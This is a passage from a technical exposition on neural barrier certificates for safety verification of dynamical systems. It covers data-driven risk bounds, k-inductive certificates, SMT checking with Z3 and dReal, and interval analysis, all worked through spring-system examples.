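Ordinary gradient descent uses every trajectory, so the compression set would be the whole sample and the bound would be ε = 1, which is useless. Rickard and colleagues therefore designed a learner that keeps a list of the trajectories it has used. At each step it normally follows the gradient for the worst trajectory on the list. It switches to another trajectory, and adds it to the list, only if that trajectory has at least as large a loss and a gradient that points the other way. The final list is a compression set. If the loss is still too high, the learner discards the listed trajectories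 and trains again on the rest. This can improve the fit, but it raises ε because all the discarded trajectories count toward the compression set.

The learner is an instance of a general scheme from *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025). The paper presents the scheme as a way to use all the data for both design and certification, without holding any out for testing.

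### What the bounds amount to

The two-variable benchmark of Rickard and colleagues is equivalent to the spring. Replacing their second variable by −y turns their equations into x⁺ = x + 0.05y and y⁺ = y − 0.05(x + y), where the superscript plus marks the next state. Each of the 100 steps advances the spring by 0.05 time units. They used N = 1000 and β = 10⁻⁵ and repeated each experiment five times with fresh trajectories. The table gives the averages.

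| System | ε for the certificate | Time | ε for safety alone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring-like benchmark | 0.044 | 7,490 s | 0.011 | 6.0 s |
| Linear system with eight variables | 0.019 | 0.28 s | 0.011 | 2.3 s |
| Spring-like, with a larger unsafe set | 0.387 | 32,360 s | 0.038 | 4.4 s |

The first certificate never failed on additional trajectories, so its risk bound of 0.044 is conservative. That bound corresponds to a compression set of about fifteen trajectories. The eight-variable system has a better bound because the number of variables does not enter the formula and the problem was easy to fit. In the third system, about 1.3% of trajectories enter the unsafe set, so no true barrier certificate exists. The method still returns a function, but with a weak risk bound of 0.387. This corresponds to a compression set of roughly 300 trajectories, many more than the unsafe ones,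 because each round of discarding removes the whole list.

The "safety alone" columns come from a simpler method that needs no network. It counts the recorded trajectories that reach Xᵤ and applies a binomial bound. If none of 1000 trajectories reaches Xᵤ, solving (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻⁵ gives a bound of ε ≈ 0.011. This method gives the tighter bound in all three cases, so it is the better choice when the only goal is to bound the probability of reaching Xᵤ. Rickard and colleagues argue that a certificate is still worth having because it could later help in designing a controller.

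The same binomial formula applies to a trained network. If B passed a test on 1000 fresh trajectories, its bound would fall from 0.044 to 0.0115. Compression is therefore mainly useful when trajectories are too scarce to set some aside for testing.

As in the continuous-time version, dense samples replace the full sets X₀ and Xᵤ. A solver could instead prove the conditions on both sets, even when f is unknown.

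### Typical trajectories and all trajectories

A system can be unsafe even when ε is small. One example is the unsafe system ẋ = x from the first section, with starts in [−1, 0.001]. If B = x − 0.001 and the horizon is 10 time units, every trajectory that starts at or below zero satisfies the finite-horizon conditions, and the probability that 1000 random trajectories all start there is 0.37. A bound of 0.02 would then be true, even though the system is unsafe.

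The bound also depends on the distribution of starting states. If an operator later starts this system only from states between 0.0005 and 0.001, every trajectory reaches the unsafe set. *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on planning among other moving agents, likewise warns that safety guarantees for the training distribution may not hold under a different one. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) points out that rare but critical violations remain possible under any such bound.

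An alternative method covers every state. Suppose L bounds how steeply the quantities in the barrier conditions change, and every state lies within a distance ρ of some sample. If the conditions hold at each sample with a margin of at least Lρ, they hold everywhere. This can require many samples. Rickard and colleagues reran a method of this kind, by Nejati and colleagues, on a two-variable motor. It used 257,149 samples to establish safety with 99% confidence, whereas their own method needed 1000 trajectories for a risk of 0.01 at the same confidence. For a four-variable system, even 10¹⁹ samples would not have given the Nejati method a useful level of confidence, while 1000 trajectories gave a risk of ε ≈ 0.020 at β = 10⁻⁵ with the Rickard method.

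In continuous time the compression method needs a bound on steepness too, because B can rise unnoticed between two recorded times. Rickard and colleagues therefore lower the permitted rate of increase by

d = t̄ · M_f · (M_B·L_f + M_f·L_B),

where t̄ is the longest gap between recordings, M_f and M_B bound the size of f and of ∇B, and L_f and L_B bound their steepness. For the spring on its square, with B = x² + xy + y² − 1, this gives d ≈ 121·t̄. With a horizon of 10, the limit on the rate of increase is about 0.13, and Ḃ is nearly zero once the weight has almost stopped. The recordings would have to be about 0.001 time units apart, which means more than 9,000 per trajectory.

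On a two-variable jet-engine model, 1000 trajectories gave ε ≈ 0.015 with 99% confidence. On a four-variable system, 100 trajectories gave ε = 0.21 at β = 10⁻⁵. The user must also know M_f and L_f, so f is not completely unknown in this version. If these constants are estimated from data and the estimates are too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

### A model from one recording

Wooding, Zhang and colleagues avoid the risk ε altogether in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*. They assume that the system has the form

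x⁺ = A·D(x),

where the dictionary D is a known list of functions of the state, such as x₁, x₂ and sin x₁, and the matrix A of coefficients is unknown. The recording must be free of noise. The approach extends a 2005 result by Willems and colleagues, which shows that one sufficiently varied trajectory determines the behaviour of a linear system.

Let the columns of D₀ be the dictionary values at successive recorded states, and let the columns of X₁ be the states that followed them. Then X₁ = A·D₀, where A is the unknown coefficient matrix. If the rows of D₀ are linearly independent, some matrix Q satisfies D₀Q = I, so A = X₁Q. Linear independence requires at least as many recorded transitions as dictionary terms.

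For the spring in steps of 0.1, the dictionary (x, y) is enough, and a recording from (1, 0) continues with (1, −0.1) and (0.99, −0.19). These three states give

A = X₁Q, with first row (1, 0.1) and second row (−0.1, 0.9),

which is exactly the map x⁺ = x + 0.1y, y⁺ = y − 0.1(x + y). The example also shows why noise matters. If the sensor reads the last position as 1.00 instead of 0.99, the coefficient 0.1 in the first row becomes 0, and in the resulting model the weight never moves.

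### Certificates that may rise for a few steps

With the model in hand, Wooding and colleagues run the usual loop of learner and verifier, but with weaker conditions. In discrete time an ordinary certificate must satisfy B(f(x)) ≤ B(x), so it may never rise. A k-inductive certificate may rise for up to k − 1 steps, by at most r per step. (The paper calls this allowance ε, but it has nothing to do with the risk above.) The conditions are:

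1. B(x) ≤ 0 on X₀.
2. B(x) > (k − 1)r on Xᵤ.
3. B(f(x)) ≤ B(x) + r wherever B(x) ≤ (k − 1)r.
4. B(fᵏ(x)) ≤ B(x) wherever B(x) ≤ 0, where fᵏ means k steps of the system.

A trajectory from X₀ starts with B ≤ 0, and condition 4 keeps B ≤ 0 at steps k, 2k, 3k and so on. Between these steps B can rise at most k − 1 times, so it never exceeds (k − 1)r. The trajectory therefore never reaches Xᵤ. As before, this holds only while the trajectory stays in the state space. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) traces the idea to k-induction, a technique for verifying hardware and software.

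In their main test, Wooding and colleagues used a two-variable system with exponentials and squared sines and cosines, setting k = 2 and r = 0.1. They rebuilt the model from a trajectory of length seven, using a dictionary of six terms. They then trained a network with four hidden neurons, two with sine and two with cosine activations, on 1000 points generated from the rebuilt model. The solver dReal, whose "no counterexample" answers are exact, found a violation in the first candidate. After they added 20 points within 0.1 of that violation and retrained the network, dReal found no violation.

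They also report two smaller tests, both with r = 0.1. For a polynomial system with k = 3, a network with two neurons passed in the seventh round. For a pendulum with k = 2, a network with 32 neurons passed in the eighth.

The verified function from the main test does not satisfy the ordinary conditions (k = 1). dReal found a counterexample near (0.639, −2), inside the initial set. This failure does not rule out another network that passes at k = 1, because Wooding and colleagues trained this one to meet the two-step conditions. Their conclusion that only the k-inductive conditions could have produced a valid solution therefore does not follow.

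In fact, when k = 2 and conditions 3 and 4 hold on the whole state space, as the original definition of these certificates requires, the function

W(x) = max{B(x), B(f(x))} − r

is an ordinary certificate. It is at most 0 on X₀ and positive on Xᵤ, and it never rises, because B(f²(x)) ≤ B(x). So the k-inductive conditions do not make more systems provable in principle. They allow a simpler function to serve as the proof, which can matter a great deal when the function is a network with four neurons.

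A reader cannot recheck the main result from the paper alone, because the paper prints B with coefficients rounded to two decimals, and the rounded function fails the two-step condition as well. Along the trajectory from (0.639, −2), its value rises from −0.2014 to −0.1980 to −0.1965. The unrounded network may still satisfy the condition, since rounding can cause errors of this size.

### How much the dictionary carries

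In these tests, "unknown dynamics" means unknown coefficients. The six-term dictionary contains the five functions in the true equations and one extra. The polynomial dictionary has exactly the five correct terms, and the pendulum dictionary has the three correct terms plus a cosine. The recordings therefore determine twelve, ten and eight coefficients respectively, and the user supplies everything else.

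If the dictionary is missing a term, a certificate can be valid for the rebuilt model even though the real system is unsafe. Suppose the true system is x⁺ = 0.5x + x³, the dictionary contains only x, and the recorded trajectory goes from 0.1 to 0.051. The rebuilt model is x⁺ = 0.51x, which fits the data perfectly. For the initial set [−0.8, 0.8] and the unsafe set |x| ≥ 1, the function B = x² − 0.81 is a valid certificate for this model, and a solver would confirm it. The real system goes from 0.8 to 0.912 and then to 1.21, which is in the unsafe set.

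The rank condition on D₀ does not detect the mistake, but one more recorded step would, because the real system moves to about 0.0256 while the model predicts 0.0260. Recording more transitions than the dictionary has terms is therefore worthwhile, since the model can be tested on the extra ones. This test can still miss a term that is negligible along the recorded path and large elsewhere.

Samari and colleagues defend the assumption for mechanical and electrical systems, where physics often supplies the form of the equations and leaves only parameters such as masses or resistances unknown. For polynomial systems, an upper bound on the degree is enough, because the dictionary can then include every monomial up to that degree. But the dictionary grows quickly. Six variables and degree three already give 83 terms, and the trajectory must be varied enough to distinguish them all. The assumption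 is also common beyond barrier certificates. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that data-based representations of nonlinear systems often rely on knowing the nonlinear terms.

*Data-Driven Model Order Reduction of Nonlinear Systems with Noisy Data* (2025) treats a complete dictionary and noise-free data as a special case. Wooding and colleagues cite it among methods that allow terms to be missing from the dictionary if the user knows a bound on their size. They also mention black-box methods that need no model and guarantee that the search ends, but those address stability instead of safety. They expect their own method to extend to noisy recordings but do not carry out the extension, and Samari and colleagues list k-inductive certificates from noisy data as an open problem. With noise, many matrices A fit the same recording, so the verifier would have to prove the conditions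 for all of them.

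## Checking a candidate with an SMT solver

When the equations are known, from physics or from a rebuilt model, a verifier can cover every state instead of a sample. An SMT solver does this by searching for a counterexample. Given a formula with unknowns, it returns either values that make the formula true ("satisfiable", or sat) or "unsatisfiable" (unsat) if no such values exist. If the formula describes a state that breaks any barrier condition, unsat means the candidate is a barrier certificate.

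### From the network to a query

The first step is to write the network out as a formula. With one hidden layer and activation function σ, it is

B(x) = Σⱼ cⱼ·σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) + d,

where neuron j has input weights wⱼ, constant bⱼ and output weight cⱼ. The chain rule then gives

Ḃ(x) = Σⱼ cⱼ·σ′(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)·(wⱼ·f(x)).

The solver needs the whole expression for Ḃ, whereas training needed only its values at the samples. The flawed candidate for the spring, B = x² + 1.2y² − 1, is a network with two squaring neurons, and the formula gives Ḃ = −y(0.4x + 2.4y), as before.

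The next step is to negate the barrier conditions. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", a counterexample is a solution of

To check a candidate barrier certificate B, an SMT solver searches for a state x that violates at least one of the barrier conditions: (x ∈ X₀ ∧ B(x) > 0) ∨ (x ∈ Xᵤ ∧ B(x) ≤ 0) ∨ (x ∈ X ∧ B(x) = 0 ∧ Ḃ(x) ≥ 0). Here X₀ is the set of initial states, Xᵤ is the set of unsafe states, X is the domain being checked, and Ḃ is the derivative of B along the system's trajectories. If the solver proves the formula unsatisfiable, B meets all three conditions. Any x that satisfies the formula is a counterexample.

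Edwards and colleagues use this strict version, with Ḃ ≥ 0 in the last part. It corrects the earlier query of Peruffo and colleagues, which had Ḃ > 0. For the flawed candidate the three parts are:

1. x² + y² ≤ 0.25 ∧ x² + 1.2y² − 1 > 0
2. 1.5 ≤ x ≤ 2 ∧ −2 ≤ y ≤ 2 ∧ x² + 1.2y² − 1 ≤ 0
3. −2 ≤ x ≤ 2 ∧ −2 ≤ y ≤ 2 ∧ x² + 1.2y² − 1 = 0 ∧ −y(0.4x + 2.4y) ≥ 0

The first two queries have no solution, but the third does. At (479/481, −40/481), B is exactly 0 and Ḃ is about 0.017, so the point lies on the boundary and B is rising there. Rounding the point to (0.996, −0.083) gives B of about 0.0003, so the rounded point does not satisfy the query, which requires B = 0 exactly.

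When an SMT solver returns sat, it means only that at least one solution exists. *Automated and Sound Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions with SMT Solvers* (Ahmed, Peruffo and Abate, 2020) introduces the solver Z3 with the true statement "if x ≥ 0 then 3x + 1 > 0", for which Z3 returns sat. Z3 would also return sat for the false statement "if x ≥ 0 then 3x − 1 > 0", because it holds at x = 1, although it fails at x = 0. To prove a statement for all x, one has to submit its negation and get unsat, as the paper's verifier does.

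### How one answer covers infinitely many states

A solver reaches unsat by reasoning about the formula, so the number of states does not matter. For example, the valid certificate for the spring, B = x² + xy + y² − 1, satisfies Ḃ = −(B + 1). Substituting B = 0 gives Ḃ = −1, which contradicts Ḃ ≥ 0, so condition 3 has no counterexample anywhere in the plane.

Most candidates do not simplify so neatly, but for polynomials, checking a finite number of cases is always enough. On the boundary of the flawed candidate, Ḃ is zero only where y = 0 or x = −6y, which gives the four points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0.984, −0.164) and (−0.984, 0.164). These points divide the ellipse into four arcs, and Ḃ cannot change sign within an arc, so testing the four points and one point from each arc settles the query for the whole ellipse. Six of the eight tests find a counterexample, because Ḃ = 0 at the four points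 and Ḃ > 0 on the two short arcs.

The same idea works with more variables. Cylindrical algebraic decomposition divides the space into finitely many cells so that every polynomial in the formula has a constant sign on each cell. The number of cells can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables, so exact solvers become very slow on models much smaller than a typical robot model.

### Z3: exact, but only for polynomials

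Z3 is a general-purpose SMT solver that handles polynomial formulas without rounding, even though their solutions are often irrational. For example, the boundary of the flawed candidate crosses the line x = 0 at y = √(5/6), which no finite decimal can express. Ahmed and colleagues explain that Z3 stores such a number as a polynomial together with an interval that contains exactly one of the polynomial's roots. It could store √(5/6) as the polynomial 6y² − 5 with the interval (0.9, 1). Because Z3 doesn't round, any state it returns breaks a condition, and unsat means that no such state exists.

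Z3 cannot decide formulas with sines or exponentials. These can come from the dynamics f as well as the network B, because Ḃ depends on both. One benchmark from Peruffo and colleagues has ẋ = e^(−x) + y − 1 and ẏ = −sin²x, so Ḃ contains an exponential and a sine even if the network is polynomial. A network with tanh activations introduces exponentials even if f is polynomial.

### dReal and the δ-weakening

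For such formulas, researchers usually use dReal, a solver built on numerical computation. No algorithm can exactly decide every formula that contains sines, so dReal solves a slightly easier problem that Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) defined in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*.

Every variable must range over a bounded interval, and δ is a small positive number. The definition first rewrites the formula so that it contains only equations of the form g = 0. An inequality g ≥ 0 becomes g − v = 0, with a new variable v that can take only nonnegative values. The δ-weakening then replaces every equation g = 0 with |g| ≤ δ. For an inequality, this has the effect of replacing g ≥ 0 with g ≥ −δ. The weakened form of the third query is therefore

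|B(x)| ≤ δ ∧ Ḃ(x) ≥ −δ, for x in X.

A δ-complete solver returns one of two answers:

- unsat: the original formula has no solution.
- δ-sat: the weakened formula has a solution.

The first answer is exact, but the second only establishes that the weakened formula has a solution. Any solution of the original formula also solves the weakened one, but a solution of the weakened formula may not solve the original. If only the weakened formula has a solution, both answers are correct and the solver may return either.

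Gao and colleagues proved that this problem is decidable even when the formula contains sines, exponentials and solutions of differential equations. In outline, for a formula that requires several equations to hold at once, their procedure lays a grid so fine that no function in the formula changes by more than δ/4 between any state and some nearby grid point. It evaluates each function at every grid point with an error below δ/8. If all the computed values at some grid point are below δ/2 in absolute value, that point solves the weakened formula. Otherwise, at every grid point some function has a true absolute value of at least 3δ/8. Its absolute value is still at least δ/8 at all nearby states, so none of them solves the original formula.

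This method works in theory, but for the flawed candidate with δ = 10⁻⁶ the grid would have on the order of 10¹⁶ points, too many to check in practice. dReal instead uses branch-and-prune, which works on whole boxes of states. On the box where x lies between 1.5 and 2 and y between −2 and 2, x² is at least 2.25 and 1.2y² is at least 0, so B is at least 1.25. Since B cannot be 0 there, the solver discards the box in one step. It splits any box that it can neither discard nor shrink. The solver returns unsat if no boxes are left, and δ-sat if it reaches a box smaller than a preset size that it cannot discard.

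An unsat answer is exact only if the pruning step never discards a true solution. Gao and colleagues also require that pruning never enlarge a box and never keep one on which the interval calculation already excludes a solution. They proved that, with a suitable minimum box size, branch-and-prune is δ-complete exactly when pruning meets all three requirements.

*Formal controller synthesis for hybrid systems using genetic programming* (2020) describes how dReal returns δ-sat together with a small region, from which the learner can draw states that break a condition or come close to breaking it. A state that only comes close is a spurious counterexample. It wastes time, because the loop retrains a candidate that may already be valid, but it cannot lead to a false proof, because the loop accepts a candidate only on unsat. Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that the loop may therefore never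 terminate, even when it has found a valid candidate.

### What the tolerance changes

For the false certificate B = x³ under ẋ = 1, the non-strict query is x³ = 0 ∧ 3x² > 0. It has no solution, so an exact solver such as Z3 correctly returns unsat, and the loop accepts the certificate.

The weakened query is |x³| ≤ δ ∧ 3x² > −δ. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the value Peruffo and colleagues use, every x between −0.01 and 0.01 satisfies it. A δ-complete solver may therefore return δ-sat and reject the false certificate, but it may also return unsat, which is equally correct. The result depends on how the solver prunes. If it inverts the cube, x³ = 0 narrows x to exactly 0, where 3x² > 0 fails, and the solver returns unsat. If a coarser step leaves a small interval around 0, it returns δ-sat. The tolerance therefore cannot replace the correct strict query, which x = 0 satisfies exactly and for which both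 kinds of solver must return a counterexample.

Tolerance can also cause dReal to reject valid certificates. Multiplying the valid certificate for the spring by a constant c gives Ḃ = −(B + c), and the weakened third query has a solution whenever c ≤ 2δ. With c = δ = 10⁻⁶, one solution is the origin, where the weight is at rest at the centre of the safe region. The scaled function is still a valid certificate, but dReal may reject it every time, so a margin only helps if it is large compared with δ.

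| Candidate and third query | Exact solver | δ-complete solver, δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| x³ with ẋ = 1, non-strict query | unsat (false certificate accepted) | either answer |
| x³ with ẋ = 1, strict query | sat | δ-sat |
| x² + 1.2y² − 1, strict query | sat | δ-sat |
| x² + xy + y² − 1, strict query | unsat | unsat |
| 10⁻⁶·(x² + xy + y² − 1), strict query | unsat | either answer |

### Why the boundary condition dominates the cost

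Peruffo and colleagues found that most of the solver's computation goes to the third part of the query. They say this is because Ḃ is usually a more complicated expression than B and because the condition applies on a very thin set.

The thinness of the boundary matters in branch-and-prune because every box that crosses it contains states with B = 0. The solver can discard such a box only by showing that Ḃ is negative throughout it, and may have to split it into very small boxes first. If the boxes need sides of 0.1, covering a piece of boundary of unit size takes about ten boxes with two state variables and about ten million with eight. The first two parts are easier to check when B has a margin on the initial and unsafe sets, because the solver can then discard large boxes immediately. For an exact solver, B = 0 usually has irrational solutions, which are slower to compute with than fractions.

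Peruffo and colleagues first check the conditions on the initial set and the unsafe set, which take less computation than the condition on the boundary. If either check yields a counterexample, the verifier sends it to the learner and skips the boundary check. The boundary check therefore runs only on candidates that already separate the initial set from the unsafe set, which early candidates often fail to do.

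If the boundary check takes longer than 60 seconds, they replace it with the relaxed query

|B(x)| < 0.05 ∧ Ḃ(x) > 0.

The solutions of this relaxed query, if there are any, fill a region with some thickness, which makes them easier to find. A solution may be spurious, since a state where B = 0.04 and B is rising breaks no barrier condition. But if the query has no solution, the system is safe, even though the query has the non-strict form that failed for x³. A trajectory that crosses from B ≤ 0 to B > 0 has to pass through values of B between 0 and 0.05, where B cannot increase because Ḃ ≤ 0. For x³ under ẋ = 1, the relaxed query has the solution x = 0.1, which rules out the false certificate that the original query misses.

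Keeping the degree of B low also helps. A polynomial in two variables has up to 10 terms at degree 3 and up to 55 at degree 9. With eight variables, it has up to 165 terms at degree 3 and up to 24,310 at degree 9. For the Darboux benchmark, Peruffo and colleagues kept the degree at 3 by placing one cubic layer between two linear ones, with ten neurons per layer, and dReal checked the result in 0.04 seconds.

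A candidate's coefficients also affect how long the solver takes. Peruffo and colleagues used a sum-of-squares program to look for polynomial candidates for their benchmarks. They passed the five it found to Z3, which proved one, refuted one and ran out of time on three. The coefficients differed widely in magnitude and had many decimal digits, which exact arithmetic has to carry through every step.

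### Dimension, width and activation

Peruffo and colleagues also ran Z3 on systems with four, six and eight state variables, where the checks over two rounds of the loop took 0.17, 1.3 and 75 seconds respectively. The networks had only two linear neurons and the equations were also linear, so the growth comes mainly from the number of variables. We can learn little from these times about hard safety problems, because the unsafe ball in the six- and eight-variable systems, as printed, lies entirely outside the state space, so no trajectory that stays in the state space could reach it. Edwards and colleagues say that SMT solving for nonlinear arithmetic does not scale well to higher dimensions and that every method built on it shares the problem.

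Width matters even more for ReLU networks. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023) timed both solvers on the two-variable Darboux system in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*.

| ReLU network | dReal | Z3 |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of 20 neurons | 0.36 s | over 3 hours |
| One layer of 32 neurons | 1.27 s | over 3 hours |
| One layer of 64 neurons | over 3 hours | over 3 hours |
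| Two layers of 10 neurons | 7.70 s | 15.81 s |
| Two layers of 16 neurons | over 3 hours | over 3 hours |

On an eight-variable system, both solvers ran for more than three hours without a result on a network with only eight ReLU neurons.

Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so the formula contains a choice between two cases for every neuron. With 64 neurons there are 2⁶⁴ combinations in principle, but few can occur. The 64 straight lines where the neurons switch divide the plane into at most 2,081 regions, and Zhang and colleagues found that only 47 on/off patterns occur along the boundary of their network. A general-purpose solver has no direct way to identify the possible patterns. Zhang and colleagues' method lists the relevant patterns first and took two seconds on the same network.

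### Kinks

A ReLU network also has kinks, where its slope jumps and Ḃ does not exist. They make up a negligible fraction of the states, but a check that skips them can accept a false certificate. For example, the earlier system ẋ = 1 is unsafe with initial set [−2, −1] and unsafe set [1, 2]. Two ReLU neurons can compute the function B that equals 2x for negative x and x otherwise. B is negative on the initial set, positive on the unsafe set, and zero only at its kink, x = 0. A check that tests Ḃ only where it exists therefore has no boundary point to test, and it passes the system even though its trajectories enter the unsafe set.

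Zhang and colleagues give a two-dimensional example with a control input u, where ẋ₁ = x₁ + u and ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂. In the sign convention used here, their candidate is B = |x₁| + |x₂| − 1, whose safe region is a diamond. On each of the four sides, some choice of u makes B fall. At the top corner (0, 1), however, the state leaves the diamond whatever u is, because x₂ grows at a rate of 5 and |x₁| is already zero and cannot fall to offset this.

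Verifiers for ReLU networks therefore replace Ḃ with a condition on the directions in which a trajectory may move at a kink. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) uses such a condition, which also covers other piecewise linear activations such as leaky ReLU.

### What the proof rests on

The proof depends on the solver's code being correct. A wrong sat answer is easy to expose by substituting the returned state into the formula, but a wrong unsat answer comes with nothing to inspect. Gao, Kong and Clarke (2014), in *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions*, report a bug they found while building dReal. With results rounded upward, the standard C library on a then-current version of Ubuntu computed a value above 10⁵³ for the sine of −2.437592. A solver that relied on this library could discard boxes that contain real counterexamples.

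dReal can record its proof steps so that a simpler program can check them. Each discarded box becomes a claim that no state in it satisfies the formula, which the checker confirms with basic interval arithmetic. Each split becomes a claim that the two parts cover the original box, which the checker confirms by comparing endpoints. If the checker can't confirm a claim, dReal has to supply more detail. In a test on 916 inequalities from the computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest packing of spheres, dReal returned unsat for 107 within five minutes each, and the checker validated 72 of those answers. Checking can take much longer than solving. One problem took 1.7 seconds to solve and 204 seconds to check, with a proof more than two million lines long.

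Z3 has also had soundness bugs. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, cites dozens of them and found further cases in which Z3 wrongly reports unsat. He extended Z3 to write a certificate with each unsat answer and had AI agents build two checkers for these certificates, with machine-checked proofs that the checkers accept only correct ones. All 3,726 queries in his test set passed, but they come from program verification. The only nonlinear reasoning that Philipp describes in the certificates is a rule about the signs of products, which covers the nonlinear steps Z3 generated for those queries. Barrier queries need much heavier polynomial algebra, so his results do not show that the checkers could handle them.

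A proof assistant such as Lean provides another independent check. In Lean, a small core program rechecks every proof against the formal definitions. This method suits certificates whose proofs are short algebraic identities, such as Ḃ = −(B + 1) for the spring. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026) presents a library of control theory for Lean, and *LLM2Cert* (2026) combines SMT solving and Lean to verify certificates that a language model proposes.

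Translating the network into a formula can also introduce errors. Training produces weights with many digits, and Edwards and colleagues round them before the check because tiny coefficients slow the solver down. This is safe as long as the rounded function is used as the certificate. Rounding after the check would leave the final function without a proof. An exact network for the spring has the weight √3/2. Rounding it to 0.87 gives B = x² + xy + 1.0069y² − 1, a slightly different function that is also a valid certificate.

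The solver's proof is about exact real numbers, but a neural controller runs with finite precision, so the proof may not hold for the controller as deployed. The certificate doesn't raise this problem because it never has to be run. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes an earlier certifier for image classifiers and similar networks that gave a false safety guarantee because of rounding. It calculated that the outputs of a network with tiny weights did not vary. The new certifier computes with exact fractions and obtains a small positive bound on the variation instead. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) also address the gap between verified and deployed networks.

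Finally, the proof assumes that f describes the real system. Suppose the friction of the spring is μ instead of 1, so that ẏ = −x − μy. For the certificate B = x² + xy + y² − 1, the Lie derivative becomes

Ḃ = −x² − μxy − (2μ − 1)y².

This is negative on the whole boundary exactly when μ lies between 4 − 2√3 and 4 + 2√3, or roughly 0.54 and 7.46. The certificate therefore remains valid under a large error in the friction, but it fails at μ = 0.5. An engineer who knows only that the friction lies between 0.6 and 1.4 can add μ to the query as a third unknown with that range. An unsat answer then applies to every friction value in the range, although the solver has to handle one more variable.

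## Checking a candidate by interval analysis

Interval analysis can check every state more directly. If the range it computes for Ḃ on a box of states lies below zero, Ḃ is negative at every state in the box. dReal uses such ranges internally, but a verifier can also use them directly and take advantage of the network's layered structure.

### Computing with ranges

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a range and each operation with a rule for ranges. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d]. Their product runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd. The square of a range starts at 0 if the range contains 0. An exponential takes its extreme values at the ends of the range, and a sine takes them at the ends or at a peak or trough in between. The method therefore also covers functions that Z3 cannot handle. A careful implementation rounds every lower end down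 and every upper end up, which makes the ranges slightly wider but ensures that they still contain the true values.

For the spring, the valid certificate is B = x² + xy + y² − 1, with Ḃ = −(x² + xy + y²). On the box where x lies in [0.9, 1.1] and y in [−0.1, 0.1], x² lies in [0.81, 1.21], xy in [−0.11, 0.11] and y² in [0, 0.01]. Adding the three ranges and negating the sum puts Ḃ in [−1.33, −0.70], so Ḃ is negative throughout the box.

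The result depends on how the formula is written. Before simplification,

Ḃ = (2x + y)·y + (x + 2y)·(−x − y),

and the same rules give [−1.79, −0.33]. Both ranges are correct, but the second is more than twice as wide. Interval arithmetic treats every occurrence of a variable as if it could vary independently of the others, which is known as the dependency problem. In the simplest case, x − x with x in [0, 1] gives [−1, 1] instead of 0.

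On a larger box, this loss can prevent the check from proving that Ḃ is negative. With x in [0.5, 1.5] and y in [−0.5, 0.5], the simplified formula still gives [−3.25, 0.5], although the maximum of Ḃ there is about −0.19. The upper end of 0.5 combines values that no single state has: x = 0.5 in x², x = 1.5 and y = −0.5 in xy, and y = 0 in y².

| Formula for Ḃ | Range on the small box | Range on the large box |
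|---|---|---|
| (2x + y)·y + (x + 2y)·(−x − y) | [−1.79, −0.33] | [−6.75, 2.75] |
| −(x² + xy + y²) | [−1.33, −0.70] | [−3.25, 0.50] |
| −(x + y/2)² − 3y²/4 | [−1.33, −0.72] | [−3.25, −0.06] |
| True range | [−1.33, −0.73] | [−3.25, −0.19] |

Completing the square leaves x in the formula only once, which is enough for interval analysis to reach a conclusive result on the large box. For most networks no such formula is available, and the chain rule gives Ḃ as the gradient multiplied by f, as in the first row of the table.

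### Splitting the boxes

Smaller boxes give tighter ranges. On the first row's formula, the upper end is too high by 2.94 on the large box and by 0.40 on the small one, whose sides are a fifth as long. Branch-and-bound uses this to check condition 3. It starts with the whole state space as one box and applies three rules:

1. If the range of B does not contain 0, discard the box, because the boundary does not pass through it.
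2. If the range of Ḃ lies below 0, accept the box.
3. Otherwise, split the box and treat each part in the same way.

If no boxes are left, condition 3 holds everywhere. Checking conditions 1 and 2 requires only the range of B on boxes that cover the initial and unsafe sets.

With the simplified formula, the verifier needs three cuts to finish checking the large box. It first cuts the box at x = 1 and accepts the right half, where Ḃ is at most −0.25. It then cuts the left half at y = 0 and accepts the upper part for the same reason. Finally, it cuts the lower part at x = 0.75, discards the piece where B is at most −0.18, and accepts the piece where Ḃ is at most −0.06.

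For the whole square [−2, 2]², splitting every unresolved box into four equal squares finishes after 109 boxes, none with sides shorter than 0.25. When the function is rewritten by completing the square, the same procedure finishes after 37. The rewriting doesn't change the function's values, so the difference comes entirely from the dependency problem.

### When splitting never ends

The first function tried for the spring was B = x² + y² − 1, with Ḃ = −2y². Both B and Ḃ are 0 at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The verifier cannot discard a box containing either point, because the box's range for B includes 0, and cannot accept it, because its range for Ḃ also includes 0. If the verifier splits the square as before, exactly eight boxes remain at every stage once their sides have length 1, four meeting at (1, 0) and four at (−1, 0). Each further split reduces their total area by a factor of four.

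These points are real counterexamples to the strict condition, and a verifier that evaluates B and Ḃ exactly at (1, 0) will find one. If the tangent points had irrational coordinates, no finite decimal could represent them exactly. Switching to the non-strict rule, which requires Ḃ ≤ 0 and a nonzero gradient on the boundary, helps only if the formula for Ḃ is simple enough. When Ḃ is written as −2y², its interval upper bound is never above 0, so every box passes. When it is written as 2xy + 2y(−x − y), the upper bound on the box [1 − h, 1] × [0, h] is 2h, which is positive however small h is.

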